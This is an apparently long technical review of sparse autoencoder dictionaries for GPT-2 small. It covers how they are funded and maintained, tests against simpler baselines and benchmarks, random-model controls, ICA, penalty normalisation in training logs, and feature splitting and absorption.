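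Maintaining the software costs far more than training the SAEs. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer of TransformerLens, asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on TransformerBridge, the library's new way of loading models. That is over 500 times the estimated cost of training Bloom's twelve SAEs. He requested another $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring, and said that $30,000 in total would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Neel Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months and disclosed that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he had no financial interest in it. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

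The library's development depended, at least for those months, on one donor who knew it well. Without continued development, users could still download the old dictionaries but would have increasing trouble running the supporting code.

Decode collects donations for Neuronpedia and SAELens through Ashgro, an organisation that handles money for charitable projects. The donors include David Chanin, who co-wrote SAELens. Lin also thanks the Long Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI safety fund AISTOF, among others. The Long Term Future Fund supported the attention SAEs too, and Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants helped fund Bloom's set. A fairly small group of donors who care about AI safety pays for most of what users get free, and that support could end if their priorities change.

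### What would have happened without the releases

Nobody recorded which studies people would have done without the public dictionaries. The papers that used them are an incomplete guide, since they omit anyone who tried a feature on Neuronpedia and gave up. Several of the groups could clearly have managed without Bloom's release, since Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary for every attention layer and Engels and colleagues trained three for a much larger model. The release probably saved them weeks. Gurnee's results came out about eight weeks after it, which suggests that speed was a large part of the benefit. The release may have mattered more to someone like Clarke, who was new to the field and had one summer.

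Bloom and Gurnee, like Nanda, were involved in more than one of these projects. Bloom co-authored two of the studies above, and Gurnee co-authored a third. Some of the apparent effect of public tools may therefore come from a few well-connected researchers sharing code and ideas. Bloom's original post also proposed some of the later projects. It recommended studying which features occur together, and asked why models perform worse with SAE reconstructions.

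There is better evidence that the availability of SAEs influences which layer researchers study. Lee and Heimersheim say they worked mainly at layer 6 because Braun and colleagues' main results concern SAEs at that layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* cites Neuronpedia's good coverage of layer 8 as one reason for choosing that layer. Clarke and colleagues could compare seven SAE widths only at layer 8, where Bloom had published them. For Mistral, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* analysed layers 8, 16 and 24, the same three layers for which Engels and colleagues had trained SAEs.

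These choices are reasonable. Using the same layer makes results easier to compare, and a researcher with no particular reason to prefer another may as well take one with good documentation. But if five papers all study layer 8 and find the same regularity, it may be a property of GPT-2, of layer 8 or of one dictionary.

It is harder to tell whether the public resources affected researchers' choice of model, because GPT-2 small was popular before anyone published an SAE for it, and Bloom chose it for that reason. Choosing GPT-2 small can also limit what researchers learn. It had the circles but could not do the arithmetic in the calendar problems, so researchers who studied only this model could not have found out what the circles were for.

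## Tests of published dictionaries against simpler baselines

Most of the studies in the previous section began with features that looked interesting. A harder test starts with a fact stored in GPT-2, such as which country Paris is in, checks whether a dictionary has features for it, and compares the dictionary with a simpler way of dividing up the same activation. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran such a test on four public dictionaries: Bloom's, OpenAI's and two end-to-end versions from Braun and colleagues. They looked for one set of features that represents a city's country and another that represents its continent.

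### Moving Paris to Japan

GPT-2 small continues "Paris is a city in the country of" with "France", and the same sentence about the continent with "Europe". The researchers run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the activation at the city's token. They then copy some of Tokyo's feature values into the Paris run. If the copied features represent only the country, the model should now complete the first prompt with "Japan" and still complete the second with "Europe". If they represent only the continent, the answers should be "France" and "Asia".

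A learned mask selects the features to copy. It has one adjustable number mᵢ for each feature:

fᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) · fᵢ(Paris) + σ(mᵢ/T) · fᵢ(Tokyo)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the mask to produce the right answers, while T falls from 10 to 0.1. With mᵢ = 0.5, the share taken from Tokyo is 51% at the start and over 99% at the end. Each feature therefore ends up either copied or left alone.

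The baseline applies the same mask to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call neurons. It is a weak baseline because those coordinates have no special status. The upper reference is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the 768 dimensions together with the mask. DAS trains on the right answers for this task, so comparing it with a general-purpose dictionary is not fair, but it shows whether separate directions for country and continent exist for an SAE to find.

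GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so each prompt starts with five solved examples. The experiments use only cities that are a single token and whose country and continent the model predicts correctly. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs for each kind of edit, with a fifth of them reserved for testing. The experiments took about 36 hours on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The final score is the average of two accuracies, one for the fact that should change and one for the fact that should stay the same. Layer 1 here means the output of block 1.

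| Features | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Neurons | 71% | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| OpenAI | 73% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Bloom | 43% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| Braun, predictions | 54% | 52% | 44% | 39% |
| Braun, predictions and later activations | 59% | 57% | 44% | 40% |

OpenAI's dictionary roughly matches the neurons across the layers, and the other three dictionaries score below the neurons at every layer tested. DAS stays near 95% until layer 7, then drops because the model has begun to move information about the city to other tokens.

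### Whether the dictionaries or the test are at fault

Making no change would score at least 50%, because the model already knows both facts about every city, so the fact that should stay the same is always right. Bloom's scores at layer 1 and both of Braun's at layer 5 are below 50%. Features that mix the two facts can't be the whole explanation, because the mask could have copied none of them. The more likely cause is the reconstruction, which replaces the original activation even when the mask copies nothing.

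Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage separately, by giving the model an unedited reconstruction and asking for the country:

| Layer | Countries correct, Bloom | Countries correct, OpenAI | Squared error, Bloom | Squared error, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 95% | 551 | 152 |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 937 | 644 |
| 7 | 88% | 79% | 4,641 | 1,219 |
| 8 | 86% | 86% | 19,557 | 1,728 |
| 10 | 23% | 97% | 532,813 | 3,297 |

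Bloom's error at layer 10 is 162 times OpenAI's. His own tests found that his late-layer SAEs explain more than 91% of the variance, so their quality alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers used nnsight, which reads raw activations, and Bloom's SAEs may need centred ones, though OpenAI's do not. The test also uses the residual stream leaving each block, so the researchers could have paired Bloom's SAEs with the wrong block. The paper does not describe how they handled either issue. If there was a mismatch, Bloom's scores partly reflect errors in the loading code.

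With an unedited reconstruction from Braun's second dictionary at layer 1, the model gets 1% of countries right. After the mask copies features from another city, the model gives that city's country 86% of the time. This difference is also hard to explain, but perhaps the two measurements treated the reconstruction differently.

OpenAI's result is harder to dismiss, because its reconstruction preserves 95% of the countries at layer 1 and it still does no better than the neurons. The neurons themselves may barely separate country from continent. Their mask for changing the country copies 89% of the coordinates, after which the country is right 96% of the time and the continent 46%. Copying the whole activation would give much the same result if slightly under half the pairs shared a continent. OpenAI's accuracies, 95% and 51%, follow the same pattern.

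DAS shows that better directions exist, but SAE training does little to favor them. Japan is always in Asia, so a feature for Japan can represent both facts and still reconstruct ordinary text well. DAS, by contrast, was trained to separate the two facts. It was also trained and tested on the same 40 cities, so its 95% does not show that its directions would work for other cities. The test is good evidence that these four dictionaries, at least as the researchers loaded them, were poor tools for this edit, but it is much weaker evidence about SAEs in general because it covers one pair of facts in one small model.

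### SAEBench and its reliability

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published a broader set of tests, SAEBench, in 2025. It has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from an explanation when a feature fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to classify a text, for example by profession |
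| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for gender corrects a profession classifier that relies on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing features for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change one fact about a city or person and leave another alone |
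| Unlearning | Whether removing features makes the model lose knowledge of a subject |

The city test above is an adaptation of RAVEL. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), SAEBench's main finding is that better scores on the usual proxies, such as sparsity and reconstruction, do not reliably bring better practical performance. The finding is based on more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, not GPT-2. The RAVEL test has data only for Gemma-2-2B, but the software can run most of the other tests on GPT-2 SAEs.

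The practical measures also have problems. David Chanin of SAELens is also a co-author of SAEBench, so he had no obvious reason to discredit it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first ran the tests five times on each of four SAEs, changing only the random seed. One of the four was a dictionary with about 32,000 features for the output of GPT-2 small's layer 6. The last column below gives the smallest meaningful difference between two SAEs tested once each, calculated with his formula of 3.93 times the standard deviation.

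| Measure on GPT-2 small | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.724 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.700 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.222 | 0.060 | 0.236 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

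For SCR with 500 features removed, the difference would have to exceed the score. The steadiest measure, sae-probes, is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 classification tasks instead of 5.

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them and made a perfect dictionary from the known features for comparison. Sparse probing mostly ranked the SAEs in the right order. At their usual settings, TPP had almost no correlation with the SAEs' true quality (−0.03), and SCR scored 11 of the 35 above the perfect dictionary. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, both scores with 500 features removed fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either TPP or SCR.

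Even the better measures can't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each, and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those were ordinary reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. His work on training and on true quality did not include GPT-2, but comparing two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same design is likely to be similarly difficult.

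His most useful experiment for someone who steers with public features is a small one on a Gemma SAE. He shuffled the decoder so that every feature got another feature's direction.

| Gemma SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

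Shuffling the decoder did not affect sparse probing or automated interpretability scores, because both use only the encoder. Explanation scores on Neuronpedia have the same limitation, so a high score is not evidence that a feature's decoder direction is right for steering. SCR and TPP both fell to about zero, so they can apparently detect a broken SAE even though they rank working ones badly.

Simpler methods have also outperformed SAEs in tests outside SAEBench. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression classified texts better than probes on SAE features, even when the training data were scarce or had wrong labels. Wu and colleagues found that prompting the model, or adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept, worked better than steering with SAE features. Researchers must know the concept in advance to use these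 methods, but they often use an SAE because they do not yet know what to look for.

### Plausible explanations of an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random, untrained weights to see what explanations the SAEs' features would get. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and TopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active features per token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated that feature.

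"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compared trained Pythia models with three kinds of random model. The first was the Pythia model before training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings. In a separate control, a token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was no pattern to find.

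In the largest model, the explanation scores for trained and random weights largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. GPT-2 small is nearer the small end of this range, so the warning may apply to it less strongly. A study of training seeds, covered in a later section, includes a similar control with GPT-2.

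A random network can produce explainable features because it treats each token consistently. Each occurrence of "cat" starts from the same vector, and random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to learn a feature for "cat". The explanation "the word cat" is then correct, although the model has learned nothing about cats. The researchers acknowledge that one could see the explanation as a faithful account of a very simple computation.

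A second measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four has 2 bits. Entropy stayed low in random models but grew with depth in trained ones, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things.

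A good explanation on a dashboard shows that a feature follows a pattern in the text, but the pattern may come from the text and the tokenizer alone. If the same word appears in every example, a reader can type unrelated sentences containing that word into Neuronpedia's test field. If the feature fires every time, it may only identify the token.

According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and reports that dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE scored well below the trained one on all six of his tests; the table above shows three of them. The outcome probably depends on how the random dictionary is built.

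### Features that match a concept but never fire

To find the feature that represents a concept, researchers often compute a direction for the concept and pick the feature whose decoder direction has the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. But the encoder determines when a feature fires, so a feature with the right decoder direction may not fire when the concept is present.

Bal first showed this in a toy model that stores properties in opposite pairs, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Suppose property A has the direction d and property B has −d. An SAE may learn one feature for both, with the direction d. Activations can't be negative, so the feature fires for A and never for B, though its cosine similarity to each is nearly 1 in absolute value. In Bal's best SAE, this happened to 2 of 22 properties. Forcing the feature to a negative value still produced B in the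 output, so the feature could be used to steer toward B but not to detect it.

The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for a deliberately poor SAE. That figure counts all 22 matches, including those below the usual similarity threshold of 0.9. In a later, more carefully controlled run, 18 matches passed the threshold and 3 of those never fired.

Bal's software accepts any SAE loaded through SAELens, and he tried it on Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy, law and beekeeping, he wrote eight sentences about the concept and eight without it. He used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Because this direction is only an estimate, he lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven of the 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features never fired. One in seven is 14%, but with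 so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

The low number of matches is weak evidence about the dictionary, because the estimated directions may be at fault. Feature 14149 was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and three other features were the closest match for another 14. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions, but he does not rule out that the method created the pattern. There is some evidence that it did. When he added concepts whose sentences all followed one template, more of them shared a closest feature. The estimated directions may all contain something largely unrelated to the subject, such as how the sentences end.

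### Features near the cutoff

Attribution graphs, which link features across layers, usually rely on the assumption that a change leaves the same features active. This is often wrong for TopK SAEs, because a small change can move a feature into or out of the top k.

If three features in a TopK SAE with k = 2 score 6, 3 and 2, the SAE keeps the first two. If a change in the previous layer then lowers the second score to 2.3 and raises the third to 2.5, the SAE keeps the first and third instead. The third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 2.5, though its score rose by only 0.5. The usual graph would predict activations of 2.3 for the second feature and 0 for the third.

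Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs for Pythia models. Switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the top k accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change, on average. When Li calculated the new scores and selected the top k again, the typical error in the predicted activations for one pair fell from 74% of the true change to 12%.

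However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output on the one task Li tried, which was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The features that crossed the cutoff implied a larger change in the activation than the model had made. Some of the switching may therefore come from the SAE's selection rule rather than from the model.

Li did not test GPT-2. If the result carries over, it matters more for OpenAI's TopK dictionaries than for Bloom's ReLU ones, because a ReLU feature's activation rises from zero without a jump when the feature switches on. Features that switched on accounted for only 5% of the change in the ReLU pair that Li measured. Rerunning the model with a feature switched off gives the exact answer, and it was also faster than the corrected graph in Li's tests. On a model as small as GPT-2, rerunning is the better way to check any important link in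 a graph.

### ICA as a cheaper rival

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a much older method than sparse autoencoders for finding meaningful directions. It centres and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then rotates the axes until the values along each one are distributed as differently from a bell curve as possible. A direction that responds to one specific thing should be near zero on most tokens and very large on a few. Statisticians measure this with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a feature that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

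Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that earlier comparisons made ICA look weak because researchers used standard software that often fails on language-model activations. In their tests on GPT-2 small with a million activations, the basic procedure converged for only 2 of 12 layers. They then scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, which raised the number to 10. For the remaining two layers, they looked for fewer components.

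They then inspected 50 random components from GPT-2 small and were confident of what 44 of them represent. Their labels include "After", "Gaming language" and "Refer to a spokesperson". They also wrote new sentences to test the labels. A gaming sentence containing "by" gave the gaming component a score of 16.4, while a similar sentence about an office gave −0.3. A second person checked all 127 confident labels for GPT-2 and two other models, and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

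This success rate is not directly comparable with those for SAEs, because nobody judged SAE features and these components under the same rules. Of the 50 components, 23 respond mainly to particular words. These are the easiest to label, and Heap and colleagues found that even untrained models have such features.

ICA did about as well as public SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing test, which used layers 6 and 10 for GPT-2 small. It did better than the SAEs on TPP when the test removed a small or medium number of features. The sparse probing result is stronger evidence, because TPP is one of the two measures Chanin advises against, and Liu and Han themselves caution against relying on it alone. ICA can find at most 768 directions in GPT-2 small, while Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 features per layer, so doing well on sparse probing apparently does not require most of a large dictionary.

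ICA components only partly match SAE features. The component for "after" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature. That feature was also the SAE's strongest on the example the researchers checked. A component for water has no close match, with a highest similarity of 0.10. A third component responds to repeated, template-like text. Neuronpedia described the SAE feature nearest to it as numbers and symbols in mathematics or code, but the researchers rechecked and found that the feature also fired on repetitive text that contained no code.

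ICA takes little enough compute to run before deciding whether to train an SAE, but it can't replace an SAE where a model represents more properties than it has dimensions. Nobody seems to have tried ICA's components on the city test, where the right answer is clear and both the neurons and DAS already have scores.

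## Retraining with a different layer, width or sparsity setting

Retraining an SAE with a different layer, width or sparsity setting, while keeping the other settings fixed, is the direct way to test how far a finding depends on that setting. Researchers have done this more thoroughly for width than for layer. For the L1 penalty, one can answer much of the question with some algebra and Bloom's old training logs.

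### How layer 8 became customary

Gao and colleagues used layer 8 in June 2024 because they expected a layer near the end to have varied features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on that layer for *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) because Gao and colleagues had used it. Elimadi also used block 8 in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). He called choosing such a layer "standard practice" and cited Gao and colleagues.

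The habit of using layer 8 may be older than the paper people cite. *MATS SAE Training*, the README of the code that became SAELens, has an example of loading one of Bloom's SAEs that includes the line `layer = 8 # pick a layer you want.` The page for SAELens version 0.1.0, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, has the same line, so a user who copied the example unchanged got layer 8.

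Bloom's published training logs, *Jbloom's workspace*, list eight runs at layer 8 with the same widths, penalty, learning rate and number of tokens as the SAEs in the paper by Leask and colleagues. Bloom co-wrote that paper, so these are probably the same SAEs. The logs use the code's old name, from before it became SAELens, so he may have chosen layer 8 before Gao and colleagues published. If so, the citation was added later as a reason for the choice.

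The later papers also don't follow the precedent exactly. OpenAI's released SAEs read the residual stream as it leaves a block, while the SAEs from Bloom's eight runs and from Elimadi read it as it enters block 8.

### A recipe without a source

The training settings in Elimadi's September 2026 paper match Bloom's from early 2024 in almost every case where the two designs allow it.

| Setting | Bloom | Leask and colleagues | Elimadi |
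|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of OpenWebText | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Activation buffer | About 500,000 tokens, refilled at half | — | About 500,000 tokens, refilled at half |
| Width | 24,576 | 768 to 98,304 | 12,288 |
| Sparsity | L1, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | L1, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | BatchTopK, average of 32 |

Four shared numbers are hard to explain as a coincidence. Elimadi gives no source for them and cites neither Bloom's post nor the paper by Leask and colleagues. He could have got them from software. The README recommends a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 small, and its example configuration sets 300 million tokens. His settings for handling dead features are instead those of Gao and colleagues.

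His study used two versions of GPT-2 small, both made by training the published model on another billion tokens. He trained one normally and the other adversarially, on token embeddings that an algorithm had disturbed to make prediction harder. He then asked whether the adversarially trained model is easier to decompose into features. Its SAEs had a squared error of 1.129, which is 2.65% lower than the 1.160 for the normally trained model. It also had fewer features active at the relevant positions of the John and Mary task (1,196 against 1,612).

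Elimadi used the same recipe for both models, so the comparison between them is fair at block 8. The ordering held for three training seeds. He also found the same trend with a measure that needs no SAE, based on how the variance of the residual stream is spread over its directions. But he did not vary the layer or the width of the SAEs, so the result for SAE features is limited to one layer and one width. The comparison also assumes that block 8 is as suitable a place to look after adversarial training as it was in the original model.

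### One penalty coefficient at twelve layers

Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every layer, and L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Activation norms also grow with depth. The rise in L0 could mean that later layers represent more things at once, or be a side effect of applying one coefficient to activations with different norms.

To separate the two, suppose that the activations at a later layer are exactly those of an earlier layer multiplied by a. The SAE can keep all its directions and make every feature activation a times as large. The L1 penalty then grows by a factor of a. The growth of the error term depends on how the code calculates it:

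| Error term | Grows by | L1 penalty grows by | Pressure towards sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | a² | a | Weaker, by a factor of a |
| Squared error divided by the variance | 1 (no change) | a | Stronger, by a factor of a |
| Squared error divided by the norm | a | a | Unchanged |

The norm is the length of the activation vector, and the variance grows with its square. If activations become four times as long, the same sparsity coefficient has a quarter of its original effect with plain squared error, and four times its original effect if the squared error is divided by the variance. If the squared error is divided by the norm, the whole loss becomes four times as large and the best solution stays the same.

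*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* and its comments contain all three cases. In the post, Bloom passes on an explanation from Georg Lang that assumes plain squared error, so that the penalty pushes less hard in later layers and L0 rises. One commenter thought that the code divided by the variance, which would have the opposite effect. Another quoted the code itself and asked about the square root in it:

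`1/(x_centred**2).sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True).sqrt()`

This line squares the 768 centred numbers of each activation, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is the norm, so the last row of the table applies.

The line alone does not prove that Bloom used the same code for the SAEs he released, but the training logs for that set allow a check. Let N be the norm of the centred activation. If the code divides by N and averages over the 768 coordinates, the logged error is

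E = ‖x − x̂‖² / (768 N)

The unexplained share of the variance is u = ‖x − x̂‖²/N², so 768 E/u should equal N.

| Layer | Logged error E | Unexplained variance u | 768 E/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00115 | 1.63% | 54 |
| 8 | 0.00989 | 7.43% | 102 |
| 11 | 0.01920 | 6.70% | 220 |

The last column varies by layer, so the logged errors were not divided by the variance, which would have made it constant. If they were plain squared errors, the last column would be N² and the norm at layer 8 would be only about 10, but other figures put it near 100. Elimadi reports his error both in the original units and after scaling every activation to a fixed length, which together imply a norm of about 101 at the same point in his version of the model. The errors that Leask and colleagues report for their eight SAEs are 108 to 121 times those in Bloom's logs for the matching runs, as expected if the logged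 errors were divided by the norm.

Division by the norm also gives the coefficient a concrete meaning. Take a feature at right angles to all the others, and let p be the product of its direction with the activation. The part of the loss that depends on the feature's activation f is

(p − f)²/(768 N) + λ f

which is lowest at f = p − 384 λ N. With Bloom's λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵, this is p − 0.031 N. The penalty therefore takes about 3% of the activation's length off every active feature, and a direction that contributes less than 3% never switches on. That is 1.7 units at layer 1 and 6.8 at layer 11, but the same share of the vector in both places.

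So Lang's explanation, which is still in the post, does not account for the rise in L0. The activation norm grows by a factor of 4 between layers 1 and 11. If the later activations were just enlarged copies of the earlier ones, the logged error and the sum of feature activations would also have grown by a factor of 4. The sum grew by a factor of 6.6 and the error by 16.6. Later layers seem harder to describe with a few directions.

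I would not read the individual L0 values as facts about GPT-2, though, because the logs contain an accidental retraining at layer 8.

The released SAE and the run of the same width in the later set also share a hook point, penalty, learning rate, amount of training text and random seed. The released SAE has an L0 of 65, but Leask and colleagues report 43 for the later run. The sum of feature activations is also lower in the later run (143 against 167), so the gap in L0 does not come only from differences in how it was measured.

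The faulty ghost gradients are one possible cause. In the logs, the ghost-gradient term was still active at the end of the released layer 8 run but was zero at the end of the later one. Among the twelve released SAEs, it was zero only at layer 10, where L0 also drops from 71 to 54. This is weak evidence, since there are only two such cases and other parts of the code may have changed between the runs. Still, a gap of 22 features at one layer is large compared with a rise of 59 over the whole network.

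The coefficient is therefore unreliable to copy on its own. Leask and colleagues give theirs as 8 × 10⁻⁵ and write the loss in its general form, with plain squared error. If they used Bloom's code, as seems likely from the logs, using that number in the printed formula would make the penalty about 78,000 times too weak at layer 8 (768 times a norm of 102). Another of Bloom's run tables lists error normalisation as a separate setting, so the same coefficient can give penalties of different effective strength even within his own experiments.

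Scaling every activation to the same length before training, as Gao and colleagues and Elimadi did, removes the problem, because a is then 1 everywhere. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* argues for a design change on similar grounds. TopK also removes the problem, because multiplying every score by a doesn't change their order. With TopK, however, L0 can't be used to learn about a layer, because the person training the SAE chooses it.

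### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. If they did, widening an SAE beyond a certain point should reveal no new features. The eight SAEs double in width at each step. The training times below come from Bloom's matching runs.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Training time |
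|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 1 h 59 min |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 2 h 3 min |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 2 h 13 min |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 2 h 17 min |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 2 h 30 min |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 3 h 16 min |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 4 h 23 min |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 7 h 5 min |

The error keeps falling, though by less each time, while L0 hardly changes after the third row. A lower error could mean that the wider dictionary captures information the narrower one missed, or that it represents the same information more precisely. The researchers distinguished between these possibilities with a method they call stitching, in which they move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves.

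A two-dimensional example shows the principle. Let x = (4, 3), and let the small SAE have one active feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 4. Its reconstruction is (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 3 reduces the error to 0 because it supplies the missing second coordinate. If the added feature instead has direction (0.8, 0.6) and activation 5, it contributes (4, 3). The total becomes (8, 3) and the error rises to 16, because both features now represent the first coordinate. Replacing the old feature with this new one reduces the error to 0, so the new feature is a refinement of the old one.

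Testing every combination of features would take far too long, so the researchers compared features by cosine similarity. They counted a feature in the larger SAE as new if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They grouped the remaining features with their matches, then replaced the smaller SAE's features in each group with the larger SAE's. Adding new features raised L0, and swapping groups lowered it again. They could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288.

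Of the 1,536 features in the second SAE, 657 were new by this measure, or 43%. Adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure". The closest features in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and that SAE reconstructs badly where the phrase occurs:

| SAE | Error where the "make sure" feature is silent | Error where it is active |
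|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.70 | 3.29 |
| 1,536 features | 2.23 | 2.52 |

Someone who searched only the smaller dictionary might conclude that GPT-2 has no direction for this phrase. Training noise is unlikely to explain so many new features, because two SAEs of the same width shared 94% of their features at the same threshold.

The 0.7 threshold is a rule of thumb that the researchers chose after looking at how similarity related to the change in error, and it misclassifies some features. They had to lower it to 0.4 for two of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, so the share of new features can't be compared between the models, though the general pattern did carry over to Gemma. The paper's main text says that the swaps improve reconstruction on average, but an appendix says that they generally increase the error. The evidence that wider dictionaries contain new features does not depend on which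 statement is correct.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The refined features often come from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Users of the two SAEs would report different numbers of base64 features, and both would be describing their own SAE correctly.

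Some features in the larger GPT-2 SAEs each resemble several features in a smaller one, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE has combined the smaller one's features, as in the red circle example from Clarke and colleagues.

The L1 penalty favours combining features such as "blue" and "square" into one. If the two are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, their penalty is 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing between them produces the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The penalty falls by 29%, although the dictionary contains no new information about colours or shapes. With TopK, the combined feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

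The sparsity penalty also causes absorption, which is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". If the "short" feature's direction also includes the part that means "starts with S", the general feature can fire on "sand", "sister" and "sugar" but not on "short", which lowers the penalty. The general feature's dashboard would still look good, because a list of its strongest examples doesn't show where it failed to fire. A user who switched it off to remove the model's information about first letters would leave that information in place for "short".

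Splitting changes how many features a user finds for a subject. Absorption makes a feature's label wrong in some cases, and a user can find these with Neuronpedia's test field only by guessing which exceptions to try.

### Taking features apart again

If large dictionaries combine simpler features, it should be possible to separate them again. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction.

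| Feature in the large SAE | Meta-features it breaks into |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words with R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check whether such lists are meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the explanations of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features. For example, "scientists" and "German" are enough to identify an Einstein feature when the other options concern topics like punctuation and football.

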